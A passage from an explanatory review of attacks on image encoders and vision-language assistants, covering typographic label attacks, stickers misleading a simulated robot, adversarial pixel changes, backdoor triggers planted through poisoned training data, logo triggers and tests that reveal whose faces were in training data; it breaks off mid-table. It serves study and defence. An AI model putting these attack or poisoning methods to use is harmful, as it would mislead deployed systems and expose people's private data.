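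Goh and colleagues also compared CLIP with people using the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" in red ink. CLIP had a very high error rate when it classified such words by colour. People can slow down when the word and ink conflict, but CLIP uses the same amount of computation on every image. Someone who stumbles over the word can still see the ink, and CLIP might likewise represent both the object and the word in an attack image but classify the image by the word.

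### A test with matched photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) introduced the largest collection of real photographs for testing this kind of attack. Nine people, each using a different phone, took 1,162 pictures, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated English word written on it. The pictures cover 660 kinds of object and 206 words, including traffic terms such as "no left turn". The largest earlier collection had 1,000 pictures but only 100 kinds of object and 100 words.

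Each photograph has two edited copies. In the clean copy, a patch in the note's colour covers the word, so the presence of a note cannot explain any difference in the results. In the synthetic copy, the same word appears on the note in a printed font.

The test gives an encoder two answers to choose from. For a clock next to a note reading "taxi", let $z$ be the embedding of the photograph, and let $t_{\text{clock}}$ and $t_{\text{taxi}}$ be the average text embeddings of 32 sentences such as "a photo of my clock". The encoder is right if

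$$z\cdot t_{\text{clock}} > z\cdot t_{\text{taxi}}$$

RN50x4, the version of CLIP whose neurons Goh and colleagues studied in most detail, gets 98.2% of the clean pictures right, but only 32.9% when the handwritten words are visible. Guessing would give 50%. With the words visible, the model picks the written word over the object about two times in three.

This score measures how often the model picks the written word over the object when those are the only two answers on offer. A real product might fail at a different rate, because its categories may not include the written word. A classifier for household goods, for example, might have no category for taxis, although the note could still push it towards some other wrong answer.

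Across 99 encoders, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and printed ones by 36. Larger notes lowered it more. Among encoders with more than 90% accuracy on clean pictures, attacks with handwritten words succeeded on an average of 359 pictures. Attacks with printed words succeeded on 341 of these, and on another 154 where the handwritten ones had failed. These results only partly support the conclusion of Westerhoff and colleagues that printed words are a reliable substitute for handwritten ones in research. Tests with printed words, including the 2021 trials, probably overstate the effect of handwritten notes on encoders.

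### Large differences under the same objective

All 99 encoders learned by matching images with captions, but their vulnerability varied widely. The worst affected, OpenAI's RN50x64, lost 67 points, while none of the 13 encoders with the least training changed by more than two points in either direction. Seven of these 13 still recognised 88–91% of the objects in the clean pictures, so they had learned to recognise most objects but apparently not to read. Caption matching is therefore not enough by itself to make a model vulnerable.

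Westerhoff and colleagues also compared ten training sets for encoders with the same architecture, ViT-B/16, and the same loss. Eight of the sets, including the two called DataComp, come from CommonPool, a large pool of captioned web images, either unfiltered or filtered in different ways. The names of the released models record roughly how many image–caption pairs each one processed, counting repeats:

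| Training data | Pairs processed | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool, captions related to ImageNet categories | 1 billion | 98.4% | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, images related to ImageNet categories | 1 billion | 98.5% | 91.0% |
| CommonPool, basic filtering | 1 billion | 98.6% | 90.1% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 1 billion | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| DataComp, a selection from CommonPool | 1 billion | 98.2% | 80.1% |
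| CommonPool, filtered in the style of LAION | 1 billion | 97.6% | 79.2% |
| CommonPool, filtered by CLIP's similarity scores | 1 billion | 98.5% | 71.2% |
| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| LAION-400M | 13 billion | 98.7% | 69.0% |
| DataComp, larger version | 13 billion | 99.1% | 68.4% |

Accuracy with the handwritten word ranges from 68% to 92%, but the choice of data does not explain all of the variation. The last three encoders processed at least 13 times as many pairs as the others, and at least two of them used batches about ten times as large. In theory, larger batches push an encoder to learn finer distinctions. Even the two DataComp encoders differ by 12 points, and the one with more data and training scored lower.

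Comparing only the seven encoders that processed a billion pairs is fairer, and their scores still range from 71% to 92%. The encoder with the lowest score was trained on pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had selected for having similar image and text embeddings. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this filter passes on CLIP's weakness. Plausibly, a model that reads would give a high score to a picture of a "Kestrel" sign with the caption "Kestrel", so its filter would keep many of the pairs that most strongly train an encoder to read. This fits the theoretical prediction that vulnerability depends on how often captions repeat printed text, but the researchers did not count such captions.

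Architecture also affects vulnerability. Two ViT-B encoders each processed 34 billion pairs from LAION-2B. With the handwritten word, the encoder that uses 32-pixel patches scored 74.7% and the one that uses 16-pixel patches scored 69.2%. Smaller patches may preserve more of each letter's shape. Among OpenAI's models, the transformers averaged 43.6% and the ResNets 35.8%. The number of parameters had no noticeable relationship with vulnerability.

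SigLIP changes CLIP's loss by replacing the choice among all the captions in a batch with a separate yes-or-no decision about each image–caption pair. With the same named training set, SigLIP encoders averaged 75.8% and CLIP encoders 69.0%, but each average covers only two encoders. The smaller SigLIP and CLIP encoders scored 77.7% and 76.7%, and the larger ones 73.9% and 61.4%. Almost all of the difference comes from the larger pair, so this is weak evidence that the change in the loss helps.

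### Vision-language assistants

An assistant passes an image encoder's output to a language model, which might detect that the written word and the object don't match. Westerhoff and colleagues showed twelve assistants the same photographs and asked what each one depicted. The options were the object and the written word, labeled (a) and (b) in random order, and the assistants had to reply with only a letter.

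| Assistant | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
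| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. All four versions of LLaVA use the same OpenAI image encoder, which scores 33.9% by itself. The version with the largest language model scores 84.9%, so the encoder's output must contain enough information to identify most of the objects. Larger assistants generally did better, but Gemma 3 did worse at 12 billion parameters than at 4 billion, and Llama 3.2 Vision did worse than a LLaVA model less than half its size.

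In one test, a more robust encoder did not make an assistant more robust to written words, although it should have helped if the assistant inherits this weakness from its encoder. Westerhoff and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA with CLIPA, a different caption-matching encoder. Used alone, CLIPA loses 25 points to handwritten words, compared with 65 for the OpenAI encoder. In the assistant, accuracy fell by 44 points with CLIPA and by 42 with the OpenAI encoder.

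The CLIPA version was also less accurate on clean pictures, at 89.7% compared with 97.2% for the other version. The experiment covered only one small language model and two encoders, with no tuning, but it suggests that an encoder's score in the two-choice test poorly predicts the safety of an assistant built on it.

The newest assistants with published SCAM results date from 2025, and later studies test other things. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 300 images that each overlay two texts, one formed by sharp outlines and the other by soft shading. People read the shaded text correctly in 96.3% of the full-size images, but no model exceeded 1%, even with instructions on how to find it. When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the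 models read 94–100% of the shaded texts. A person and an assistant can therefore read different words in the same picture. The images contained no objects, so the test does not measure whether a false label would still make a model misidentify one.

Other attacks use written words as instructions. They exploit a model's tendency to follow instructions, and do not require it to confuse a thing with its name. *QuISE* (2026) describes researchers using text in images to bypass an assistant's safety training or replace its task. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found that GPT-4o complied with 36% of harmful requests when they were typed, but at most 8% when they appeared as images. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) extends typographic attacks to another task, judging whether an image is AI-made.

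### Does the word hide the object?

*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (Cheng, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that CLIP's encoder captures both the written words and the object, and that the errors come from the answers CLIP has to choose from. If a picture shows a cat with the word "dog" printed on it, neither "an image of a cat" nor "an image of a dog" describes it fully. Early explanations held instead that the words draw the encoder's attention away from the object, so that it captures too little of it.

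Researchers printed false category names on 500 ImageNet photographs and added fuller captions to the options CLIP could choose from, such as "an image of a cat with a word dog written on top of it" and "an image of a dog with a word dog written on top of it". Accuracy rose by 30 points for a smaller CLIP model and by 58 for a larger one.

A simplified calculation shows how this can work. Suppose the picture's embedding is $z=a\,c+b\,d$, where $c$ and $d$ are perpendicular directions of length one for "cat" and "dog", and the written word makes $b$ larger than $a$. With the short options, "cat" scores $a$ and "dog" scores $b$, so the word wins. If the embedding of "a cat with the word dog" lies halfway between the two directions, it scores $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, while "a dog with the word dog" still scores $b$. The correct description wins when

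$$a>(\sqrt{2}-1)\,b\approx 0.41\,b$$

The object can therefore determine the answer even when it is much weaker than the word in the embedding, as long as the options account for the word.

This is good evidence that the embedding still encodes the object, but it is not yet a practical defence. The fuller options contain the attack word, so someone has to read the word in the picture before writing them. CLIP's ordinary classifier also remains vulnerable, even if the embedding encodes the object.

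Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect in LLaVA-1.5. They tested it on 1,570 images with questions about objects, colours, numbers and common-sense reasoning. When they printed a wrong answer on each image, average accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.2%, and accuracy on object recognition fell from 97.8% to 35.6%. Prompts that asked the model to describe the visual details before answering reduced the average gap between normal and attacked images from 42.3 points to as little as 18.2. Adding an instruction to ignore the printed text reduced it to 13.9.

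Westerhoff and colleagues had no such success when they added the sentence "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks." This may be because their assistants still had to answer with a single letter, while Cheng and colleagues' longer prompts made LLaVA write a description first. That description gave the language model text about the object to use in its answer.

Their results are more convincing than their explanation, which is that fuller text options redirect the encoder's attention. They base this on heat maps of the image regions that contribute to each answer. But CLIP's image encoder never receives the text options, so the options cannot change how it processes the picture. The maps more likely show which regions support which description. LLaVA's image encoder doesn't receive the prompt either, because the prompt goes to the language model.

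The two explanations could also both be partly right, since the encoder may keep both the object and the word but give the word more weight. *Dyslexify* (2025) and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) support this by showing that suppressing the parts of the encoder that process written words reduces the effect.

### A household robot

A wrong label matters more when a machine acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) simulated a household robot that must find a named object, pick it up and carry it to a given place. A detector called DETIC outlines the objects in view, and CLIP compares each outlined region with the name of the target. If the similarity reaches 0.28, the software marks that region as the target on the robot's map of the home.

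The attacker places a sticker with the target's name on it, such as "cup", where the robot will see it before it sees the real cup. In tests without stickers, real targets scored 0.28–0.30 and other objects scored 0.17–0.25. A sticker that scores as high as a real cup passes any threshold the cup passes, so raising the threshold does not help.

The robot was unreliable even without an attack. It completed 10 of 1,199 trials, and in another 49 it failed only when putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu restricted the attack to these 59 trials so they could attribute a wrong choice to the sticker. The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them, or 67.8%. In 37 cases it took the sticker itself, and in the other three it took a knife in front of the sticker. It delivered the wrong item to its destination in seven trials. In the 19 trials where the attack failed, the viewing angle or an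 obstruction kept the sticker's score below the threshold.

The error persists in the robot's map. Once the software has marked the sticker as a cup, the robot can explore elsewhere and later return for it without checking again. Iranmanesh and Liu propose a second check just before the robot grasps anything. That might catch some errors, but the sticker was still in view at that moment, so the same classifier could easily make the same mistake.

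The 67.8% figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers placed the stickers to be as visible as possible. They had also added CLIP to the robot themselves, since its original software used only DETIC. They say DETIC is not vulnerable to written words, but they did not test it with stickers. They also report fooling EmbCLIP, a navigation system that other researchers built around CLIP, but give no success rate.

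### The missing comparison

Goh and colleagues wrote that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons. Testing this requires models that lack such neurons, which the published trials do not include. The 2021 attacks, the 99 encoders in SCAM and the tests by Wang and colleagues all involve caption matching. Cheng and colleagues tested CLIP and assistants that use encoders of the same type. There appears to be no published trial of false written labels on a DINO-type encoder or on a classifier trained only on fixed labels. The robot study came close to such a trial, but it assumed the result for DETIC instead of measuring it.

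SCAM's scoring makes this comparison difficult because it needs text embeddings that match the image embeddings, and DINOv2 has no text encoder. The 2021 attack doesn't need text embeddings, so researchers could train linear probes for DINOv2, CLIP and an ordinary classifier on the same ImageNet photographs, then print "trash" on the same 1,000 test images. They would also need to print meaningless strings of the same length, since eight copies of any text cover part of the object and could cause errors. They would then measure how much more often "trash" leads to the label "waste container" than a meaningless string does.

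If only CLIP's probe changed its prediction to "waste container", that would support a link with captions, although the models' different training images could also explain the result. If DINOv2's probe also changed, captions would not be necessary for the attack. A label-trained classifier might also respond to words that often appear on objects in its training photographs, without having learned to read in general. Testing it on words that never appear in those photographs would help show whether it had.

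## Pixel changes, poisoned training data and identity tests

Even if the missing trials showed that self-supervised encoders ignore false labels on stickers, their training objective might leave them just as exposed to other attacks. Attackers can change an image's pixels too slightly for anyone to notice, or add altered pictures to the training data. They can also use a finished model to find out whose photographs its developers collected.

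### Attacks on the embedding

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each a brightness level from 0 to 255. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the gradient, meaning how much the loss $L$ would change if each of these numbers changed slightly. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), moves every number by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

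$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),\qquad L(x+\delta)-L(x)\approx\epsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Each term in the sum may be tiny, but there are 150,528 of them and they all have the same sign. Stronger attacks, such as projected gradient descent (PGD), take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

The loss normally belongs to one task, so the attacker has to know what the model is for. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), removed this requirement by attacking the embedding itself. If $f$ is the encoder and $\mu$ is its average embedding over a sample of images, the attack looks for the small change $\delta$ that minimises

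$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\; f(x)-\mu\big)$$

Subtracting $\mu$ matters because some encoders' embeddings all point in roughly the same direction. After the attack, any system that uses the encoder gets an embedding that has little to do with the picture. Developers often build many products on the same public encoder, so one altered image could disrupt all of them.

Pulfer and colleagues tested this on DINOv2 with changes averaging about 2.6 brightness levels. The smallest DINOv2 model, with a simple classifier on top, recognised 96.3% of a set of everyday photographs before the attack, and 0.1% after they attacked the lists of numbers for the image's patches. The same altered images reduced the score for outlining objects from 81.4 to 11.6. An attack designed for outlining did slightly more damage to that task but left classification accuracy at 40.6%. The model still scored 95.8% after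 heavy JPEG compression and 94.5% after blurring, so good results on ordinary damage are weak evidence that a model can withstand deliberate attacks.

Caption-matching encoders did no better. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on a set of ImageNet-style photographs fell from 56% to 0.03%. The researchers also attacked SigLIP inside PaliGemma, a vision-language assistant, without using the assistant's language model. PaliGemma's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 38.7% on counting questions and from 95.9% to 76.0% on yes-or-no questions. We can't rank the objectives from these results, because CLIP and DINOv2 both collapse at this attack strength and the tests used different images.

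The attack often failed when the researchers computed it on one encoder and tried it on another, and resizing or flipping the image can undo it. Retraining all of DINOv2's weights for a new task raised accuracy on the attacked images from 0.2% to 92.4%. LoRA, a popular method that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them, raised it to only 10.4%. A company that adapts a public encoder with LoRA would still be vulnerable to anyone with the public version.

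### Is self-supervision more sensitive?

Weaker attacks can show differences that strong ones hide. In *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022), Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues trained the same architecture with three different objectives on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They used nearly the same distortions and the same number of training passes for each objective, and averaged the results over five runs. AutoAttack, in the last column, combines four strong attacks.

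| Objective | Unaltered images | FGSM, 8 levels | AutoAttack, 1 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 95.4% | 29.6% | 18.6% |
| Contrastive, using labels | 95.5% | 38.8% | 24.3% |
| Contrastive, without labels | 92.7% | 26.8% | 13.7% |

The middle row shows that contrast alone does not cause the problem. With labels, the loss pushes apart only pictures from different categories, whereas without labels it pushes apart any two photographs, even if both show cats. Gupta and colleagues argue that training without labels therefore spreads each category out and leaves many pictures close to the boundary with another category, where a small change can move them across. With labels, pictures from different categories were on average 1.98 times as far apart as pictures from the same category, compared with 1.19 times without labels.

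They tested the explanation by changing the training so that it stopped pushing apart pictures whose embeddings were already very similar. Accuracy under the FGSM attack rose from 26.8% to 33.6%, closing more than half of the gap with the labelled version. They did not test caption matching, but if the explanation is right, CLIP should have a similar weakness, because its loss also pushes a photograph away from other captions that describe it equally well.

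Their results for public ImageNet models are harder to interpret. Under an FGSM attack with changes of a quarter of a brightness level, SimCLR lost 65% of its accuracy and a label-trained classifier lost 50%. BYOL, a self-supervised method that, like DINO, makes no comparisons with other images, lost 47%. An ordinary image file can't store a quarter of a level, so this measures sensitivity more than practical danger. PGD with changes of one full level left all of the ResNet models they tested, whether trained with or without labels, below 2% accuracy.

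Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*. They compared seven self-supervised models with a label-trained one. All eight used the ResNet-50 architecture and were trained on ImageNet's images. Averaged over many attacks, the label-trained model lost 55% of its accuracy, while two models trained with contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCoV3, lost 53% and 46%.

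Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of attacks. The average in Çağatan and colleagues includes universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every image. On FGSM alone, their figures almost match the earlier ones, with losses of 65% for SimCLR and 49% for the label-trained model. But two of their other FGSM results count against Gupta and colleagues' explanation. MoCoV3, which pushes different photographs apart, lost only 43%, while DINO, which does not, lost 67%.

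Architecture mattered about as much as the objective. Replacing MoCoV3's ResNet with a transformer of similar size raised its average loss from 46% to 61%, while a larger transformer lowered DINO's from 55% to 42%. The task mattered too, and when the researchers attacked systems for outlining objects, every model lost between 73% and 78% of its score. Knowing that an encoder is self-supervised therefore doesn't help much in predicting how well it will withstand pixel changes.

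### Hardened CLIP models

Developers can help CLIP resist adversarial pixel changes by training it further on images that contain them. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this also helps with other difficult images. It tests 22 models, including three of OpenAI's CLIP models and six trained this way. One test, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 unaltered photographs that standard classifiers got wrong but people identify correctly about 90% of the time. Another has 1,000 real photographs of objects with misleading words attached.

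The hardened models scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on the photographs with misleading words. Both scores were lower than ordinary CLIP's, although the two groups had similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Heat maps suggested that the hardened models still relied on text. Protecting a model from one attack may therefore make it more vulnerable to another, even when its original objective stays the same.

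The result is a reason for caution about these models, but it may not apply to others. The study compared groups of models, so differences in size or the extra training could explain part of the gap. Jia and colleagues also found that SigLIP2, a newer caption-matching family, did best overall. Its developers changed both the data and the loss, so its advantage can't be credited to either one alone.

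### Planting a trigger through captions

Poisoning attacks alter the training data. Some aim to make the model misclassify one particular picture. A backdoor attack instead makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer for any picture that contains a trigger, such as a small checkerboard patch.

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) tried both attacks on CLIP models they trained on 3 million captioned web images. For the backdoor, they pasted a patch covering about 0.5% of the image onto unrelated photographs and gave each one a caption containing the target word, such as "basketball". The patch is the only thing these photographs have in common, so detecting it helps the encoder match them to their captions, just as reading a brand name does. Pairs of images with the patch typically had a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary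 pairs.

With 300 altered pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the backdoor worked against zero-shot classifiers about half the time. An attack to make the model misclassify a single chosen picture needed only three copies of that picture with false captions to succeed 40% of the time. The poisoned models were about as accurate as usual on ordinary images, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

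Uncurated captions make poisoning easy because the attacker writes them. Anyone can post a picture of a dog online with a caption about basketball, and nobody reviews it before training. An attacker might get the same picture into ImageNet, but a person would then label it "dog". Earlier attacks that left the labels correct typically needed to alter about 1% of the training data, according to Carlini and Terzis.

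This advantage comes from the review process, not the classification loss. If attackers could choose the labels, a classifier would be easier to poison than CLIP, because a false label directly trains it to give the wrong answer. With CLIP, the attacker can only try to move an image's embedding and hope that the final classifier misclassifies the image. Training can also reduce the loss on a false image-caption pair by changing the text encoder instead of the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis made this less likely by using many different captions, because changing how the model represents one patch is easier than changing how it represents hundreds of sentences. A classifier trained on unreviewed hashtags would probably be as vulnerable to poisoning as CLIP.

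A larger dataset does not necessarily weaken a poisoning attack. The same 300 altered images worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million. With only 75 altered images, the attack weakened once the dataset grew past a million. Larger models were also easier to poison. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, while one with 30 million learned it every time. These experiments are small by current standards, so they don't show how many images an attacker would need among billions.

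### Planting a trigger without labels

Self-supervised training uses no captions, but an attacker can still poison it by altering the images, as Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*. They chose a category, such as Rottweilers, and pasted a patch onto half of its training pictures, about 650 images or 0.5% of a 100-category subset of ImageNet. The patch appeared only in Rottweiler pictures, so the encoder learned to represent the two similarly. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the encoder's embeddings, using clean, correctly labelled pictures. When they pasted the patch onto test pictures of other things, the classifier often labelled them as Rottweilers.

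They repeated this with ten categories and patches. Of the 4,950 test pictures from other categories, models trained with BYOL misclassified an average of 1,442 as the target, and those trained with MoCo v2, a contrastive method, misclassified 461. Without poisoning, both averaged fewer than 25. Results varied widely between categories, from 289 to 3,682 for BYOL.

The attack had little effect on models trained on older puzzles, such as putting shuffled pieces of an image in order or predicting how far an image had been rotated. A masked autoencoder made only 82 such mistakes. This may be because it does not match two views of an image. However, the researchers also retrained the whole masked autoencoder before testing it, which could have weakened the trigger's effect.

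When Saha and colleagues put the patch in only one of the two crops, MoCo v2's mistakes fell from 461 to 52. This suggests that a trigger, like a printed name, helps the encoder match crops only if both contain it.

The attack on self-supervision altered about twice as many images as the attack on caption matching, 650 compared with 300, although they made up a share of the dataset fifty times as large, 0.5% compared with 0.01%. Carlini and Terzis found that the number of altered images matters more than the percentage, so the percentages probably overstate how much harder self-supervision is to poison. The self-supervised attack still looks weaker, because it usually succeeded less often even though its patch covered about 5% of the image, ten times as much as theirs. It also failed at 0.05% of the dataset, or about 65 images. A fair comparison would use the same images, patch and classifier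 for both objectives.

### Detecting and removing triggers

Defences can act at different stages. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) tries to protect CLIP during its initial training. *CleanCLIP* (2023) proposes another defence and tests it on models with triggers planted in 1,500 of their 3 million training pairs. A 2025 conference paper looks for individual poisoned samples in CLIP's training data, while *Assimilation Matters* (2025) tries to detect backdoors in finished vision-language models. Checking the finished model would be especially useful to companies that download an encoder without seeing its training data.

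Saha and colleagues defended self-supervised encoders by training a new network to imitate the poisoned one, using only clean images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the new network has no examples of the poisoned network's response to copy. With clean images equal to a quarter of the original dataset, this reduced the average number of mistakes from 1,683 to 38, but accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With less clean data, accuracy fell further.

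### Logos and other accidental triggers

Web data also contains triggers that nobody planted. For *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025), Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues collected about 87,000 logos, symbols and pieces of text from a public set of captioned images. They pasted these onto test photographs and searched for the ones that most often produced a particular wrong answer. The attacker only needs to query the model, and ten test images per category were enough to find effective examples.

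Text that only resembled a category's name could still mislead the models. "Senors" pushed them towards "senior", and "J^P^N" towards "Japan". Red-and-white designs also pushed them towards Japan, and brown logos towards brown hair. Some attacks succeeded up to 90% of the time, and combinations of text and graphics came close to 100%. To exclude errors caused by the pasted item hiding something important, Qraitem and colleagues counted only photographs that the model still classified correctly when a blank patch covered the same spot.

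Text was the most effective, followed by logos with text and then graphics without text. The results for pure graphics are somewhat ambiguous because a brown logo, for example, adds brown to the picture and so could affect a model that had never learned about logos from captions. Several tests also offered only a few answers, such as whether a person is smiling, which makes it easier to push a model to the wrong one.

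OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable. SigLIP and LLaVA did somewhat better, but attacks found on one model often worked on others. More careful selection of the training data helped only slightly. Telling the model about the added text or logo reduced the attacks' success by up to 15%, and helped least with graphics that contained no text.

The tests did not include a self-supervised encoder, but the paper describes a related weakness in a label-trained classifier. ImageNet's pictures of cartons often have watermarks in Chinese characters, and earlier researchers found that ResNet-50 can associate the characters with the category "carton". This is the closest known case to a typographic attack on a label-trained classifier, though it involves only one kind of watermark.

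### Matching faces with names

*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for whether a particular person was in a model's training data. The tester needs the person's name and some photographs of them, but no access to the model's internals. For each photograph, CLIP chooses the best match from 1,000 names, each placed in a sentence such as "a photo of [name]". The tester repeats this with 21 different sentences. If the correct name is the most common choice across the photographs for at least one sentence, the tester concludes that the person was in the training data.

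In one experiment, Hintersdorf and colleagues added photographs of 100 actors, labelled with their names, to a dataset of 2.8 million image–caption pairs and left out another 100 actors. With 75 photographs of each person, the test identified more than 95% of those included and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of those left out. It identified about two-thirds of those included with ten photographs each, and about a quarter with a single photograph.

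They also tested public models trained on LAION-400M, using people who appeared in it fewer than 300 times. The test identified at least 69% of them and produced no false alarms, but they could find only eight suitable people who were not in the dataset. A test that wrongly flagged 30% of such people would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of the eight, so the smaller dataset gives better evidence about false alarms.

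The paper also argues that false alarms should be extremely rare, because the chance of guessing the right name for $k$ photographs is $(1/1000)^k$. This assumes the guesses are independent, but a model that associates a face with a name because of the person's apparent age or ethnicity may repeat the same lucky guess for every photograph.

The test is possible because captions often name the people in the picture, so recognising a face helps the image encoder pick out the right caption. Anyone can then check whether CLIP connects a face with a name by typing the name into its text encoder. A self-supervised encoder might group photographs of the same person, but its training doesn't connect them with a name. A classifier would learn the connection only if its labels were names, as in a face-recognition system.

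The experiment does not fully separate the effect of names from the effect of faces, because the added actors had both in the training data and the others had neither. Adding photographs of some people with captions that say only "actor" would help separate the two. If CLIP could not name those people, that would show that it learned to name the added actors from the names in their captions, not from their photographs alone.

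Self-supervision removes the easy link to a name, but an encoder can still reveal that someone used a photograph without permission. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe a 2021 attack on contrastive image encoders that tests whether a specific photograph was in the training data. Different crops of a training image tend to have more similar embeddings than crops of an unfamiliar one, because the loss directly rewards that similarity. They also report that image classifiers can represent people from their training data in tighter clusters than strangers.

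### Attacks by objective

There is no good evidence that resistance to written words makes an encoder safer overall. In the table below, "measured" means researchers tried the attack or observed the weakness directly, and "inferred" means the conclusion follows from how the training works. The figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the objectives.

| Attack | Caption matching | Self-supervision | Classification training |
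|---|---|---|---|
| False written labels | Measured: often succeed, but vary greatly with the data | Untested | Untested |
| Pixel changes aimed at a task | Measured: assistants and classifiers built on CLIP-type encoders fail | Measured: sensitivity varies with method and architecture | Measured: no consistent advantage or disadvantage |
| Pixel changes aimed at the embedding | Measured: CLIP falls to 0.03% | Measured: DINOv2 falls to 0.1% | Inferred: the same method should work |
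| Planted trigger | Measured: 300 pairs in 3 million | Measured: about 650 images in 130,000; weak against some puzzles | Measured: about 1% of the data if labels stay correct |
| Logos and web artefacts | Measured: up to 90% success, more in combination | Untested | Measured only for a watermark linked to "carton" |
| Linking a face to a name | Measured: over 95% identified in a controlled test | Inferred: not possible without adding names later | Inferred: possible if the labels are names |
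| Testing for a training photograph | Measured | Measured for contrastive encoders | Measured |

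## Training experiments that separate the objective from the data

Comparing finished models rarely shows which of their differences matters, but researchers can find out by training new models that differ in only one way. Few of these experiments include an attack, but several measure whether a model can read text in images, which typographic attacks depend on.

The experiments bear on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a model's ability to read comes from caption matching. The second is that it comes from the data, so any objective would produce a model that reads if the training data contained enough text. The third is that many objectives might teach an encoder to recognise the letters in "mug", but only caption matching would place a picture of the word near photographs of mugs. A false label can fool a model only if its encoder makes this connection, so a model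 could read well and still be hard to fool. Alternatively, models that resist false labels may simply be less well trained.

### Captions that repeat printed words

In theory, caption matching rewards a model for reading text in images only to the extent that captions repeat that text. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions do this in LAION-2B by running a text-recognition program on nearly 2 billion images and comparing the words it found with the captions. The caption repeated at least one word from the image in 33% of all pairs, and in about 60% of pairs whose images contained text. Across the dataset, 15% of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30% when near matches were counted to allow for the program's spelling mistakes.

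Reading text in the image is useful even when only a third of captions repeat it. In the example of the shop whose brand names provide 12 bits, reading would then provide an average of about 4 bits per pair.

A program that only compares the text printed in an image with the caption can't detect whether the rest of the image also matches the caption. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 LAION image-caption pairs by hand. In 21% of them, printed text was the only part of the image that matched the caption, as on many book covers. In another 19%, both the text and the rest of the image matched, as with a wine bottle that has "vintage" on it and the caption "vintage wine".

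Some of this repetition comes from the way people build the datasets. LAION's creators kept only pairs to which OpenAI's CLIP gave a similarity of at least 0.28. Lin and colleagues painted over the text in LAION images and scored the pairs again. The average similarity fell from 0.336 to 0.297, whereas painting over areas that matched the text regions of other images lowered it only to 0.326. A filter that uses CLIP therefore favours captions that repeat printed words. Among images that contain text, 16% of caption words repeat that text in CC12M, whose creators did not use CLIP, compared with 28% in LAION-2B, although other differences in cleaning could account for part of the gap. This bias also helps explain why, in the SCAM comparison of training sets, CLIP-filtered data produced the most easily misled encoder among those with equal training.

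### Training with and without repeated words

Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models on different samples of LAION-2B with the same settings. A ResNet-50 trained on 12 million pairs reached 36.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet when the pairs were a random sample, 40.9% when none of the images contained text, and 12.9% when all of them did. Training only on images with text produced the models that were best at matching a picture of a word to the word itself, but it made them worse at recognizing objects.

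Text in the images lowered accuracy only slightly by itself. In a smaller experiment with 3 million pairs, accuracy was 19.3% when every image contained text but no caption repeated it, compared with 20.4% for a random sample. Accuracy was 1.2% when every word of every caption appeared in the image. Those captions also tended to be shorter, which may have lowered accuracy further.

To test reading on more realistic tasks, the researchers used BLIP, a model that combines caption matching with other caption-based objectives. They trained it on the same kinds of sample, then fine-tuned each version on the tasks.

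| Training pairs (3 million) | Questions about text in images | Finding an image from a caption that mentions its text | Questions about ordinary photographs |
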